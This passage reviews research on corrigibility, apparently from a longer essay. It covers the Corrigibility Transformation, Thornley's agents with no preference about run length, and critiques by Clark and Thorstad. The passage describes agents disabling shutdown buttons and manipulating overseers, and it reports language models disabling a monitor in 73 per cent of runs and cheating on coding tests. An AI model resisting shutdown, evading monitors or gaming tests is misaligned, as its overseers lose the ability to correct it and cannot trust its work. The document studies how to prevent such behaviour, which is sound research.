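*Corrigibility Transformation* replaces the agent's goal with one that favours the same actions but also favours accepting shutdown and other corrections. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid towards a target. The direct path crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button a short way off the path disables such requests. If the designer does nothing, the robot takes the direct path and refuses any request. If she forbids refusal, it presses the button first. If she rewards acceptance, it keeps going back to the tile to trigger a request.

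The transformation has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal at no cost. It then has no reason to spend anything on preventing requests.
2. Score each action by how well the agent predicts it would do in the long run if it refused, whether or not it does refuse. Award the score as soon as the agent chooses, and make it care only about that score.
3. Add a small bonus for choosing to accept.

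Let the target be worth 10, the detour to the button cost 2, and the tile trigger a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Button first, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The transformed robot takes the direct path and shuts down if asked. It gains nothing by staying on for later scores, because its objective doesn't include them. It also can't gain by tampering with its scoring, because it receives the score for an action before that action has any effect.

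The paper proves that the design works for any goal that does not value its own preservation, and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody makes a request. The design needs no uncertainty about human utility, but it requires accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused the request. It also assumes that an action's consequences don't depend on which goal the agent has. For the design to cover any new agents that the original one creates, the designer must be able to recognise actions that would create incorrigible agents.

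In one experiment, three language models could pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor would shut a model down if its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent. They still tried to cheat about 92 per cent of the time, as the proposal predicts, because the transformed goal favours the same actions as the original except for resisting correction. But the models only read about the goal in a prompt, so the result may be due more to their willingness to follow instructions than to the scoring rule.

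The transformation removes any reason to give up task value to avoid a request, but the robot may still avoid one by accident or because doing so raises task value. If a detour out of earshot raises the value of the task by 0.01, the transformed robot scores 10.11 for the detour and 10.1 for the direct path, so it takes the detour. Carey's robot with compensation for shutdown failed in the same way. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect, and suggests adding methods that make it cautious about its impact. It also acknowledges that an agent that accepts correction can do a lot of damage before anybody asks it to stop.

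### No preference about when it ends

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem that relies on fairly standard assumptions. It shows that an agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed, or prefer that it not be, and will try to bring about what it prefers. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that if the agent has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to either one will make the agent prefer it.

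People who have no preference between two options often still have none after one option improves slightly. Someone torn between a job in Paris and a job in Rome may remain torn after the Paris employer adds 100 euros to the salary. Thornley proposes designing agents that lack preferences in this way about how long they run. Such an agent would have preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same time, but none between courses in which it runs for different times, however much better one of them was.

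Consider a robot that collects coins. It can leave its switch alone, or spend a coin to disable it:

| | Chance of a short run | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 80% | 3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Disable the switch | 10% | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An ordinary robot chooses by the last column, so it disables the switch. Thornley's robot compares only runs of the same length. Disabling the switch loses a coin in both the short and the long runs, so it leaves the switch alone. It behaves as if it could not affect when it is shut down, and it needs no information about what people want.

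The main objection is that running for longer is sometimes worth a great deal. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (with Thornley) trained simple agents on this principle by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages about 50 when it could always get 100. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and notes that the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness, which compares runs only with others of the same length, differs from the ordinary one.

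A robot's indifference to running longer matters little if people decide how long it runs by switching it on and off as they need it. It matters most for robots that are supposed to keep themselves running.

*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different objection, that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. Suppose the robot has received an order that will almost surely end its run within a minute. It can spend the minute handing over its work, worth 5, or starting a project worth 1,000 if the shutdown fails. If it ignores how unlikely that failure is, it may start the project. As with the transformation, the robot has no reason to turn down a way of avoiding shutdown that also earns it an extra coin.

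Philosophers have also worried that somebody could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

### Whether uncertainty is needed at all

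These designs don't need uncertainty about human utility, so such uncertainty can't be the only way to get an agent that accepts shutdown. Clark makes this point about Thornley's proposal. Clark also argues that any agent with a settled goal gains from making human intervention less likely, unless the goal itself depends on people's control or welfare. But this argument assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to Thornley's agents.

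An agent that correctly values everyone's welfare would not harm humanity, but it might manipulate the few people who can stop it. Clark estimates that there are roughly 20,000 of these overseers in a population of 8.1 billion. If the agent's goal simply adds up welfare and counts only the overseers' own loss, manipulating all of them subtracts at most about 0.00025 per cent of the total, so the goal would deter the agent only if it had almost nothing to gain from manipulating them. A goal that treated the overseers' autonomy as inviolable would avoid this problem, as would one that gave weight to everybody's interest in keeping control.

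Clark also describes a way out that relies on an agent's uncertainty about its own performance rather than about what people want. An agent that is certain of its goal may still expect to make mistakes in pursuing it, and so value people who catch them. The off-switch game already covers this case, because U is the utility of the proposed action and an action can fail. Suppose a robot knows its owner wants coffee, worth 5, but thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of spilling it on her papers, at a loss of 20. G is then 4.75 and L is 1, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less than about 17 per cent of the time. If it learns to spill only one cup in a thousand, the limit drops to 0.4 per cent. Clark likewise expects agents to have less of this reason to keep oversight as they become more competent.

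Thorstad questions how much protection anyone needs. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares about what follows from interfering with its shutdown button, but not about the interference itself. An agent that cares about respecting people's requests could prefer to obey an order rather than ignore it, even if it were certain about everything else. Thorstad also reports that a DeepMind team removed all resistance in three of the models from the shutdown tests by telling them how to shut themselves down.

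Thorstad concludes that the case for expecting resistance in a catastrophe rests on assumptions nobody has yet defended properly, so designers should be wary of giving up much performance to prevent it. This is a reasonable objection to a design that sets an agent's lifespan at random, but it has less force against a rule that takes effect only when somebody orders a shutdown, since such a rule sacrifices little performance if it proves unnecessary. Designers would also still have to build an agent that cares about respecting requests, and Benavoli and colleagues' top-ranked goal is one attempt to do so.

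### A reason to seek correction

None of these designs gives an agent a reason to want better instructions. A robot with a strict ranking obeys the orders it receives. The transformed robot accepts corrections but gains nothing by prompting them, and Thornley's robot just won't give up anything to avoid them. Nayebi's agent does ask, but mainly because it scores a point for asking, even if the answer is useless.

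An uncertain robot benefits from the content of the human's answer. In Russell's version of the hotel example, deferring to Alice is worth 15.4 to Rob if she errs 10 per cent of the time and 16.7 if she errs 5 per cent of the time, so Rob gains 1.3 if it can halve her error rate by mentioning the building site next door. Rob has a similar reason to wait until she is awake and paying attention before asking. These incentives support vigilance, the condition that is hardest to write down as a rule.

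*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines the two approaches. The robot still compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and then by an uncertain estimate of human utility. It handles this estimate as in the off-switch game, deferring when Δ is positive. Human error affects only the second comparison, because Benavoli and colleagues assume that even an error-prone person can give a shutdown order correctly.

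In such a robot, "no" and "shut down" would have different effects. If Alice says no to the hotel, Rob treats her answer as evidence and may look for a plain room. A bad prior could stop Rob from asking her, but Rob would still shut down if she told it to, even if it thought she was mistaken.

With only two layers, Carey's cleaning robot would still take the detour through the garage, where it would receive no order and so would not disobey one. Adding Nayebi's second goal would fix this, because the detour stops the switch from working. Carey's small verified module would be a natural place for both goals. The designer would leave out Nayebi's first goal, so that the robot asked only when it expected the answer to be worth having.

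The designer would still have to decide whose orders count. A strict layer can't adjust for how reliable someone is, so the driverless car has to recognise that the toddler is not authorised to stop it. She would also have to handle actions that finish before anyone can object. With Neth's figures and a 2 per cent error rate, Rob books without asking, and an order to shut down comes too late to prevent it. That hardly matters for a hotel booking, but for the plan that turns the sky orange, the robot would need a further rule that made it ask before doing anything irreversible, however sure it was that people would approve.
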